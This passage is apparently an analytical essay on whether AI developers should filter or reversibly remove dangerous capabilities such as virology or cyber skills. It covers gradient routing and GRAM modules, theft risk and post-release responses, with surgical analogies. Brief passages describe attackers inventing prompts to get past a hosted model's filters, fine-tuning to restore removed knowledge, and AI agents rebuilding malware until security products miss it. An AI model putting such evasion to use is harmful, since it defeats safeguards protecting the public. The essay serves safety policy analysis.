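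If the developer could learn the truth only by releasing the capability, the expected loss from removal would stay at 12, and waiting would be the best policy, with an expected loss of 10.6. If there is a chance *s* of learning the truth while the capability is absent, the expected loss from reversible removal is 12 − 5.4*s*, which is lower than the loss from waiting when *s* is above 26%.

AI developers can learn a lot without a public release. They can test the full model internally, run uplift trials with volunteers and watch what happens when other companies release similar models. They can also count the dangerous requests that a hosted model still receives when it lacks virology knowledge, although some attackers who know this may go elsewhere.

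A small release may also be enough. Suppose the developer gives the capability to a tenth of its users, the damage is proportional to use, and the developer learns the truth from this release. The expected loss is then 5.4 + 1 + 0.6 = 7.0, nearly as low as with independent learning. Vetted users would probably do less damage than a random tenth, but the developer would also learn less from them about what everyone else might do.

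A removable module is most valuable when a model stays in use for a long time and the evidence arrives early. If the developer was going to train a new model after the first period anyway, it can filter the current model and decide again for the next one, for the same total of 6.6.

### How surgeons keep options open

A woman who has her ovaries removed can no longer conceive naturally, but she can store eggs or embryos first. *Management of Patients with Epithelial Ovarian Cancer*, a comparison of international guidelines, reports that the European, British and American ones all advise doctors to discuss this with BRCA carriers. Storing them only partly preserves fertility, and it does not replace the hormones that the ovaries produced. *Risk Assessment and Fertility Counseling for Hereditary Gynecological Cancer Syndromes* cites a pooled live-birth rate of 33% (confidence interval 22% to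 46%) for breast cancer patients who used frozen embryos.

Doctors can also freeze ovarian tissue, but *Early breast cancer in young BRCA carriers* advises against this for most carriers because they have a higher risk of ovarian cancer. Putting the tissue back could restore the risk that the operation was meant to remove.

Surgeons can also operate in two stages. Growing evidence suggests that the most common type of ovarian cancer begins in the fallopian tubes. A surgeon can therefore remove the tubes once a carrier has finished having children, and take out the ovaries several years later to postpone menopause.

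*Menopause-related quality of life 5 years after salpingectomy with delayed oophorectomy* (Gootzen, Hermens and colleagues, 2026) reports on TUBA, a Dutch study in which 410 carriers chose to have their tubes removed first and 160 chose to have their tubes and ovaries removed together. After five years, menopausal symptoms, scored from 0 to 63, had worsened by 1.8 points more in women who lost both together and took no hormones than in those who chose two stages, but the difference could be due to chance. About 18% of the two-stage group had already had their ovaries out. Excluding those women raised the difference to 2.4 points, with a confidence interval from 0.1 to 4.8. The benefit of delaying ovary removal seems real but modest, and it lasts only while a woman keeps her ovaries. The evidence is limited because the women chose their own treatment and only 41 of those without hormones answered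 at five years.

It is less clear how well the first stage prevents cancer. By July 2025, no woman in TUBA whose tissue had looked normal at her first operation had developed ovarian cancer. But zero cases among about 400 women is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.7%, and most of these women were still younger than the age at which the cancer usually appears. *TUBectomy with delayed oophorectomy as an alternative to risk-reducing salpingo-oophorectomy* (Steenbeek, van Bommel and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger study of 3,000 carriers that should give an answer in 2036. Its participants also choose their own treatment, because carriers in earlier studies were unwilling to be assigned one at random. For BRCA1 carriers, the researchers will accept the two-stage approach if they can rule out an increase in cancer of more than 2 percentage points.

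The first operation also provides information about the second. Pathologists examine the removed tubes, and in one 42-year-old TUBA participant they found an early growth that can develop into cancer. When surgeons then removed her ovaries, they found an early-stage invasive cancer.

A developer could also filter out the few papers on making viruses more dangerous, which most virologists never use, and keep the rest of virology in a form it can remove later if evidence of misuse appears.

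### Confining a subject to one part of a model

In ordinary training, any text can change any weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to control which parts of a network learn from which text. Ordinary training subtracts the gradient from the weights to reduce the error, and gradient routing first multiplies it by a mask that depends on the text. In simplified form, the change to a weight *θ* after the model reads text *x* is

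change in *θ* = −*η* × *m*(*x*) × gradient

where *η* is the step size. If the mask *m*(*x*) is 1, the weight learns from the text as usual, and if it is 0, the weight stays as it was. To make a subject removable, Cloud and colleagues took three steps:

1. Add extra units to some of the network's layers.
2. Train the model from scratch, using masks to direct what it learns about the subject into those units.
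3. Delete the units, then briefly train the model on ordinary text to repair the damage.

The method can work even if the developer identifies only some of the relevant text. In one experiment, the researchers routed only the word "California" to a single position in the network, but that position also came to represent related words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". The researchers call this absorption. Once some units are useful for a subject, the model also uses them for similar text, which leaves less for the other weights to learn.

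Deleting the units could do a lot of damage to the model's performance on ordinary text. In a model with 700 million weights, the researchers routed 20 words related to virology to the units. Deleting the units raised the prediction error by 1.69 on dangerous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary educational text. After the repair and some retraining on two biology texts, the error was still 0.18 higher on dangerous biology and 0.03 higher on ordinary educational text.

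*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced a less disruptive version called selective gradient masking. Training on text about the target subject changes only a reserved set of weights. For some ordinary text, training switches those weights off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Unlabelled text trains the whole model in the usual way.

They used it to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights they had trained on Wikipedia. At the same level of general knowledge, the model retained less biology than models trained on filtered text, but it needed about 5% more computing to reach that level.

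Shilov and colleagues also measured how much knowledge ends up in the general weights when labels are missing. They trained a model on English and Spanish stories, left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, and then deleted the weights reserved for Spanish. Afterwards, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 1 million Spanish tokens. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all 144 million. In models with 8 million to 64 million weights, the share of knowledge that ended up in the general weights fell as the models grew.

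### GRAM

Roland and colleagues extended this approach to several subjects at once in July 2026. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small module for each subject to every layer. If *h* is the input to a layer, *E*₁ the general part and *E*₂ to *E*₅ four modules, the output is

*E*₁(*h*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*) + *m*₃*E*₃(*h*) + *m*₄*E*₄(*h*) + *m*₅*E*₅(*h*)

Each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. In the main test, training on general text switched on a random module 20% of the time, so that the model's general ability would not depend on which modules were present. Training on text about one of the four subjects always updated that subject's module, and updated the general weights half the time. Updating the general weights more often makes the model better at the subject when the module is on, but also means the model knows more about the subject when the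 module is off.

This test used a model with 800 million weights, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, computer security, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised code. Roland and colleagues measured ability with a compute ratio, which compares each model to an ordinary model trained on all the text. A ratio of 0.6 means a model predicts text as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training.

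Deleting a module reduced ability in its subject about as much as never training on that subject, and left general ability close to the ordinary model's. Fine-tuning on a small sample restored most of the ability that an unlearning method had suppressed, but restored much less after GRAM or filtering.

The four modules also worked together, although training had never switched them all on at once. The model performed the same on virology with all four on as with only the virology module on. One training run should therefore produce sixteen usable versions, though a developer would still have to test the ones it planned to serve.

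#### Comparison with LoRA adapters

A simpler option is to train a model on filtered text, freeze its weights, and then train an add-on, called an adapter, for each subject. Roland and colleagues built these adapters with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that adds relatively few new weights. For one subject at a time, the adapters did about as well as GRAM at keeping and removing knowledge.

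Switching on several adapters together reduced performance on every subject, which did not happen with GRAM's modules. GRAM also did better when the researchers removed half of the labels. The compute ratio on subjects the model was supposed to lack was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both LoRA and filtering, because the LoRA and filtered models had learned those subjects from the unlabelled text.

The test favoured LoRA in one respect, because each subject had little text and adapters may lack the capacity to learn a subject from much more. A developer with accurate labels and only one small subject to control could still reasonably choose LoRA because it is simpler.

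#### Larger models and remaining limits

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, keeping virology and removing the other subjects. GRAM and LoRA matched filtering closely at almost every size, and larger models lost more ability when a subject was removed. At 5 billion weights, GRAM's performance on virology did not fit the trend, which the researchers attribute to their training settings. They trained the models at the two largest sizes only once.

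These results are less reassuring than they may seem. The compute ratio is a relative measure, and Roland and colleagues caution that larger models are still better in absolute terms than smaller ones at the subjects removed from them. Fine-tuning also restored less of the removed knowledge in larger models, but the researchers used the same 512 passages for every model, even though larger models had more training text, and an attacker with more passages would recover more.

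The GRAM experiments tested only how well the models predict text, before the training that turns a model into a useful assistant. That later training could strengthen or weaken the separation between subjects. Some dangerous knowledge may also be too mixed up with general knowledge for any method to separate. Anthropic, whose researchers worked on GRAM, is "not sure it ever will be" used in a production model.

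### What it costs to restore a subject

A developer can restore a filtered subject without repeating the whole training run. In the Wikipedia experiment, a strictly filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one after training on 92 million tokens of biology and the same amount of other text. The total, 184 million tokens, is about 5% of the 3.7 billion used in the original training. If the share were the same for a model that cost $300 million to train, restoring biology would cost about $15 million. Restoring a narrower subject, such as virology, might cost much less.

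The LoRA results also suggest that a developer can add a subject later with little loss of quality, at least in small models. But Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that a model may learn a subject less well from fine-tuning than from pretraining. The developer also has to repeat some of the safety tests after changing the weights.

Switching on a module takes almost no computation, so modules have the greatest advantage when needs change quickly or differ between users. But anything that makes it easier for the developer to restore a capability can also help an attacker restore it.

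| Method | What the developer needs to restore the subject | What someone with only the released weights needs | What a thief with all the developer's files needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Fine-tuning or a new training run | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning |
| Unlearning | The saved original model | A little fine-tuning | Nothing more |
| Adapter or module left out | The saved adapter or module | About as much fine-tuning as after filtering | Nothing more |

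### Stolen weights

In the two-period example, the expected loss was 12 from permanent removal and 6.6 from reversible removal. Suppose there is a probability *t* that someone steals the complete model, including the module, at the start. If the capability is hazardous, the thief can do 100 of damage in each period, which adds 0.1 × 200 × *t*, or 20*t*, to the expected loss from reversible removal. If a filtered model would be useless to the thief, reversible removal is still the better choice as long as *t* is below 27%.

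If the damage were 1,000 per period, the limit would fall to 2.7%. For a capability that could cause an epidemic, even a small risk of theft may therefore be a good reason to filter it out, despite the extra cost of restoring it.

A developer can reduce this risk by storing the module separately from the rest of the model. Each module in the 800-million-weight test had only 49 million weights, so it would be easy to encrypt and keep offline. But a module that serves vetted laboratories has to be on a working server, where someone could steal it. If the capability turns out to be too dangerous for anyone to use, the developer should delete every copy of the module, since keeping one would preserve the risk without any benefit.

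### Models that keep learning

Removal may not last if a model continues to learn after release. A commenter on the LessWrong post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues announcing GRAM asked whether the method would still be useful for such models. Someone replied that it would, arguing that the developer of a hosted model could notice and step in if a user supplied enough virology to replace what was missing, and that the user would need to provide a huge amount of text for the model to process.

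That is a good answer for material in a single user's prompt, at least on a hosted model. It is less convincing if the model's weights change as it learns, because many users could each contribute a little virology without any single contribution looking suspicious. Anyone who later used the model could then use everything they had contributed.

Gradient routing might help here too. Absorption works only if the module is present while the model learns, so a developer could switch on every module during updates and remove the restricted ones before serving the model to the public. Nobody seems to have tested this. Until someone does, a developer whose models keep learning should repeat its tests for the removed capability after each update.

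## Whether a later response will be available

The case for leaving a dangerous capability in a model depends largely on *r*, the share of the harm that a later response averts, and *k*, the cost of that response. Both vary heavily with circumstances. Similarly, a healthy organ can be safe to keep in someone who can get medical help but worth removing from someone who can't.

### The same organ with and without rescue

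*Prophylactic cholecystectomy in transplant patients* estimated deaths among transplant recipients who had gallstones but no symptoms. Waiting led to 44 deaths per 1,000 among heart recipients and 2 per 1,000 among kidney and pancreas recipients. Removing the gallbladder after the transplant led to 5 per 1,000 in both groups, so the better policy differed only because waiting was more dangerous for heart recipients. If gallstones cause complications equally often in both groups, those complications must be about 22 times as deadly for heart recipients.

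Removing the gallbladder before a heart transplant led to 80 deaths per 1,000 patients, presumably because people with failing hearts tolerate surgery badly. For these patients, it is best to operate after the transplant but before the gallstones cause trouble.

Healthy people can also be out of reach of a surgeon. The Australian Antarctic Division requires doctors who spend the winter at its stations to have their appendix removed first, but doesn't require this of anyone else. Each station usually has only one doctor in winter, and evacuation is impossible for part of the year. The doctor can treat anyone else who gets appendicitis, but nobody can treat the doctor. The rule dates from the 1950s, when a doctor on remote Heard Island got appendicitis and was difficult to evacuate. In 1961 a doctor at a Russian station had to remove his own appendix under local anaesthetic.

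*Prophylactic surgery prior to extended-duration space flight* (Ball, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2012) cites an appendicitis rate of up to 43 cases per million person-days in the Australian programme. At that rate, a doctor's chance of appendicitis in a year would be 1.6%, compared with 0.14% at the ordinary rate for people in their early thirties.

*Submarine medicine as an analog for spaceflight* reports that antibiotics work in up to 85% of appendicitis cases on submarines, although treatment without surgery fails in about 30% of cases within a year. So even at the high Antarctic rate, a doctor who still has an appendix would have only a 0.2% to 0.5% chance of needing an operation that nobody else at the station could perform.

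Christiansen, of the University of Melbourne, opposes compulsory removal. She argues that the appendix supports the immune system, which extreme environments weaken, and that a quarter to a third of patients have complications after surgery. That rate comes from people who had surgery for suspected appendicitis but turned out to have a normal appendix. They were ill enough for a surgeon to operate, so the rate may overstate the risk for healthy doctors. Still, the case for the Australian rule is weaker than it was before there was good evidence on antibiotics.

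The case for preventive surgery seems stronger for a mission to Mars. Ball and colleagues estimate that evacuation takes about a day from the International Space Station, four days from the Moon and 9 to 12 months from a Mars mission. For *A Risk-Benefit Analysis of Prophylactic Surgery before Extended-Duration Spaceflight* (2017), Carroll, Reyes and colleagues simulated a 2.5-year Mars mission with a crew of six.

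| Organs removed before the mission | Chance of an illness that calls for evacuation | Chance of a death |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7% | 2.41% |
| Appendix | 18.4% | 2.33% |
| Gallbladder | 18.0% | 2.47% |
| Both | 18.8% | 2.39% |

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of Prophylactic Surgery Before Extended-Duration Spaceflight* (Reyes, Carroll and colleagues, 2021), surgery barely changed the risk of death and slightly raised the risk of an emergency, because it leaves scar tissue that can later block the bowel. The paper concludes that its analysis does not support removing either organ. *Surgery for interplanetary space missions* (Khanna, Li and colleagues, 2026) agrees and reports that nobody has adopted the practice.

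This result depends on how common appendicitis would be in space. At the bowel-obstruction rate Carroll and colleagues assumed, removing the crew's appendixes would lead to an expected 0.024 obstructions during the mission. Without surgery, the expected number of appendicitis cases is 0.020 at the ordinary rate but 0.24 at the Antarctic rate. If spaceflight raises the rate as much as Antarctica appears to, surgery could be the better choice.

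The Mars case also shows that a low *r* is not enough to justify removal. Without rescue, a blocked bowel is as hard to treat as an inflamed appendix. A low *r* is not enough in epidemics either, because removal can also leave vaccine researchers worse equipped.

### What a developer can do after release

The developer of a hosted model can respond to misuse in many ways. *Deployment Corrections* groups these into restrictions on users, frequency of use, model features and use cases, followed by shutdown. The developer has to notice the misuse before it can do any of these.

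| Response | What makes it slow or costly |
|---|---|
| Detect the misuse | Analysts have to find it among a huge number of ordinary requests |
| Block accounts | Attackers come back with new accounts or stolen ones |
| Add classifiers | The developer has to build and test them, and they also block some honest users |
| Restrict features, such as web access or long prompts | Products that rely on those features stop working |
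| Withdraw the model | Every customer loses it, including any that run essential services |

Misuse is hard to detect partly because many people use a model through another company's product, so the developer may not know who they are. Attackers can also spread their requests over weeks so that no single day looks suspicious. If the developer makes its alarms more sensitive, analysts get more false alarms and may start to ignore all alarms.

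Attackers can also move faster than any investigation. Anthropic describes one criminal group that stole a software company's data in bulk within hours of first gaining access. In another intrusion, the attacker started with a single stolen credential and had full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. But one attacker spent roughly three weeks using an AI access key stolen from a victim to attack other organisations. Blocking that key after a day would have prevented most of those later attacks, but a response that slow would have been too late for the victims who lost their data or control of their systems within hours.

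Blocking an account is a small enough step to take on weak evidence. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Anthropic banned accounts associated with biological research even though it was unsure what the researchers intended. Withdrawing a model on equally weak evidence would be much harder to justify.

Withdrawing a model does more damage as more people come to depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many products could depend on either. Withdrawing a model that hospitals or power companies use could lead to deaths. The developer may also lose customers to a less careful competitor, which gives it a reason to wait too long before withdrawing the model. *Deployment Corrections* recommends that developers agree on backup systems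 with important customers and write contracts that allow sudden restrictions. These preparations lower *k*, but they take time, so a developer has to make them in advance.

Even a quick response may leave some of the harm in place. If a user has already obtained and circulated the design of a pathogen, closing the account does not retrieve the design. It can only stop that user from getting more help, while better safeguards stop others from doing what that user did.

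A developer's ability to respond also depends on what other models are available. *Deployment Corrections* describes a scenario in which another company's model leaks. Attackers use it to invent prompts that get past the filters on a stronger hosted model, faster than its developer can fix the filters. The developer considers limiting the stronger model to trusted customers, but withdraws it completely because attackers could hack into those customers' accounts.

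### Why nobody can recall released weights

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't see what they ask, close their accounts or make them use a filter. The developer can take down the original download page, but existing copies keep working and people can share them. *Deployment Corrections* excludes open-weight models from its framework because the restrictions it describes are "largely unenforceable" for them.

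A hosted model can end up in the same position if someone steals its weights. An attacker can also copy some of its abilities without the weights, by training another model on its answers. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic found a covert, industrial-scale campaign of this kind.

Open release also makes the danger harder to estimate, because people keep finding ways to make existing models more capable. They may connect a model to new tools, or write software that lets it work through a long task by itself. If this makes a hosted model dangerous, the developer can restrict it then, but the developer of an open-weight model has to account for these future improvements when estimating *p*, before release.

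For an open-weight model, *r* is still above zero because other people can respond. Police can investigate an attack, software companies can fix flaws, and health agencies can contain an outbreak. The developer has very little influence over how well they respond.

### What waiting depends on

A policy of waiting needs a warning before the worst of the harm, a response that is faster than the harm, and someone who is responsible for acting. If the harm builds up evenly over time, a rough estimate of *r* is

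*r* = (chance of noticing a warning) × (share of the harm still to come when the response starts) × (share of that remaining harm that the response prevents)

Suppose an attacker does damage at a steady rate over 21 days. The developer has a 70% chance of noticing the misuse, and if it does, it responds on day 3 and prevents 80% of the remaining damage. With these invented numbers, *r*, the expected share of the damage prevented, is 0.7 × 18/21 × 0.8, or 48%. If the attacker needs only two days, *r* is zero because the damage is done before the developer responds.

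The earlier worked example assumed an *r* of 90% for a hosted model, which gave a threshold of 5.7%. With an *r* of 48%, the threshold falls to 1.2%. A developer that overestimates how fast it can respond may therefore leave a capability in a hosted model that should be removed in advance.

Silent gallstones are safe to leave because pain usually comes before anything dangerous. Misuse of a hosted model can also give early warning. ABC News describes a case in which Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have altered how the chikungunya virus spreads and evades the immune system. Such research could lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. Whatever the applicants intended, the warning came while they were still seeking funding. If they had planned the same work with an open-weight model, its developer would have received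 no such warning.

Having someone responsible matters most when there is little time. *Deployment Corrections* describes a hypothetical case in which a model's answers stop matching users' requests in the middle of the night. An automatic limit shuts off most access once more than 3% of responses are unsatisfactory. The head of the security team shuts the model down completely without waking the chief executive, because the company has already given the team that authority. Without that authority, employees might spend crucial hours looking for someone willing to make an expensive decision.

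### Patching software and containing a pathogen

People can respond to a software flaw later by patching it, but installation is slow. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses an industry average of about 63 days to fix a known flaw, and assumes that protection spreads evenly over those nine weeks. Suppose attackers can already exploit the flaw when the patch comes out. All machines are unprotected in the first week, and the unprotected share falls by a ninth of all machines each week after that. In total, attackers do as much damage as they would in five weeks with no patch.

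A patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out how to exploit machines that haven't installed the update. Landolt and colleagues cite evidence that this once took days or weeks and now takes hours. Attackers can also adapt to other defences. Anthropic describes a suspected Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected.

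Defenders can still win this race if they find the flaw first or if users install the patch quickly. An epidemic is harder to catch up with because it grows by itself. If cases double every five days, starting the response 30 days late means facing 64 times as many cases. Shipping a software patch 30 days late allows about another month of attacks, which may do great damage but don't usually multiply like this. Self-spreading malware is an exception, and a virus is easier to contain if a vaccine is already stockpiled. In general, though, *r* should be higher for software flaws than for a new pathogen.

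### Restricting a model that finds software flaws

Anthropic faced this problem in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Landolt and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute found it to be the first model to complete a simulated network intrusion. In April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners access to the model to find flaws in their own software. Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser before any public release, about ten times as many as it had found with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

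A week later, Anthropic released a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.7, to everyone. Anthropic said it had tried during training to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning to weaken them more than its other abilities. It also added safeguards that detect and block high-risk requests, and invited security professionals to apply to a Cyber Verification Program if they wanted to use the model for legitimate work such as testing a company's defences. Anthropic described these steps as preparation for eventually making models as capable as Mythos Preview broadly available.

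The announcement does not show how much the training achieved. Anthropic said that Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks, but it was also worse at ordinary programming. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports that, on one programming test, Opus 4.7 scored 64.3%, Mythos Preview 77.8% and Opus 4.6 53.4%. Comparing two versions of Opus 4.7, one trained with the reductions and one without, would be a better measure of their effect. The gain in programming over Opus 4.6 suggests that the reductions did not ruin closely related skills.

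By September, Anthropic's stronger models had safeguards that, according to the company, greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber tasks. Its investigators found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or Mythos-class models. All the cyberattacks they described used weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

This is encouraging evidence about the safeguards. However, the investigators may have missed some misuse, and attackers may have preferred models that were easier to use. The attacks also did serious damage without the strongest models. Restricting only the most capable model therefore leaves much of today's cyber risk in place, although it may prevent a worse kind.

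### A head start for defenders

Landolt and colleagues used game theory to study whether a developer should give defenders a new AI model before releasing it to everyone. In their game, an attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. A defender has to find the same flaw, then build, test and ship a patch. Each side attempts one step a week, and a better AI model raises the chance that the step succeeds.

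If a step succeeds with probability *κ* each week, it takes 1/*κ* weeks on average. Adding up the steps, with one week to ship the patch, gives these times for a single flaw:

| Models in use | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 on both sides | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Mythos Preview on both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Mythos Preview for the defender, Opus 4.6 for the attacker | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

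Releasing Mythos Preview to both sides makes the defender faster but increases the attacker's lead from 1.5 to 3.1 weeks. Giving it only to the defender puts the defender 1.5 weeks ahead.

In the full game, both sides choose which of several flaws to work on, and attackers can also learn from a finished patch. Landolt and colleagues solved it backwards from the final week, much as researchers did for the timing of surgery in BRCA carriers. With two flaws, the best policy was to give defenders exclusive access to the model for 24 weeks. Compared with immediate public release, this reduced attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 per week and prevented damage equal to about three and a half weeks of unhindered attacks on one flaw. Withholding the model from both sides did worse than giving defenders a head start, because defenders then had no advantage.

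The 168 days is only a rough figure. With one flaw instead of two, the best head start was about half as long. It also depends on how much is lost by delaying public release. Landolt and colleagues had no data on that loss, so they had to choose a value. To estimate the success rates from test results, they used a panel of five simulated experts, all run on one language model. When they varied these estimates within the panel's range of disagreement, a head start was still the best policy in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on which models they compared.

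A more serious problem is that the game has only one developer. If a competitor releases an equally capable model after a month, defenders lose most of their head start. The game also assumes that no attacker gets in through a defender's account. The benefit is therefore likely to be smaller in practice, but defenders still gain more from getting a model first than from getting it at the same time as everyone else.

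This supports leaving cyber skills out of the public version of a model until defenders have fixed the most important flaws. A head start would help less in biology unless defenders could use it to develop lasting protection, such as a vaccine or better outbreak detection.

### Preparing society instead

Some people argue that withholding capabilities is the wrong main strategy. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), argues that once a few leading developers have a capability, it soon becomes cheap enough for many others to build. She calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer" and thinks society should use it to prepare. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), also prefer resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They argue that restrictions on who can have powerful AI are hard to enforce,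 and that concentrating it in a few hands makes society more fragile.

The threshold formula supports part of this argument. Removing a capability from one model does nothing about other models, whereas faster patching or better disease surveillance reduces the harm from all models, including open-weight ones, and from attacks that don't involve AI. If better defences raise *r* from zero to 50% in the earlier open-weight example, the threshold for durable removal doubles from 0.63% to 1.25%.

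The main argument against relying on a later response is that dangerous capabilities may spread before defences are ready. *Deployment Corrections*, although it is about responding after release, calls prevention "the best cure" and warns that competitive pressure could lead companies to rely too heavily on later responses. For some harms, such as a fast-spreading new virus, nobody yet knows how to build a defence good enough to make prevention unnecessary.

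Withholding and resilience can also support each other. Suppose that good defences take three years to build, and that until they exist, a widely available capability has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. If it spreads immediately, the risk over those three years is about 3%. If withholding delays its spread by two years while people build the defences, the risk falls to about 1%. But if people start building only once the capability has spread, the risk is still about 3%, and the delay has only postponed it by two years.

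The value of a delay depends on whether anyone is using the time to improve defences, which a developer can partly check. Before counting on better defences, it can ask whether software companies are fixing the flaws its partners report, or whether health agencies have funded the surveillance they plan. If that work has not started, the developer should use today's *r* in the formula.
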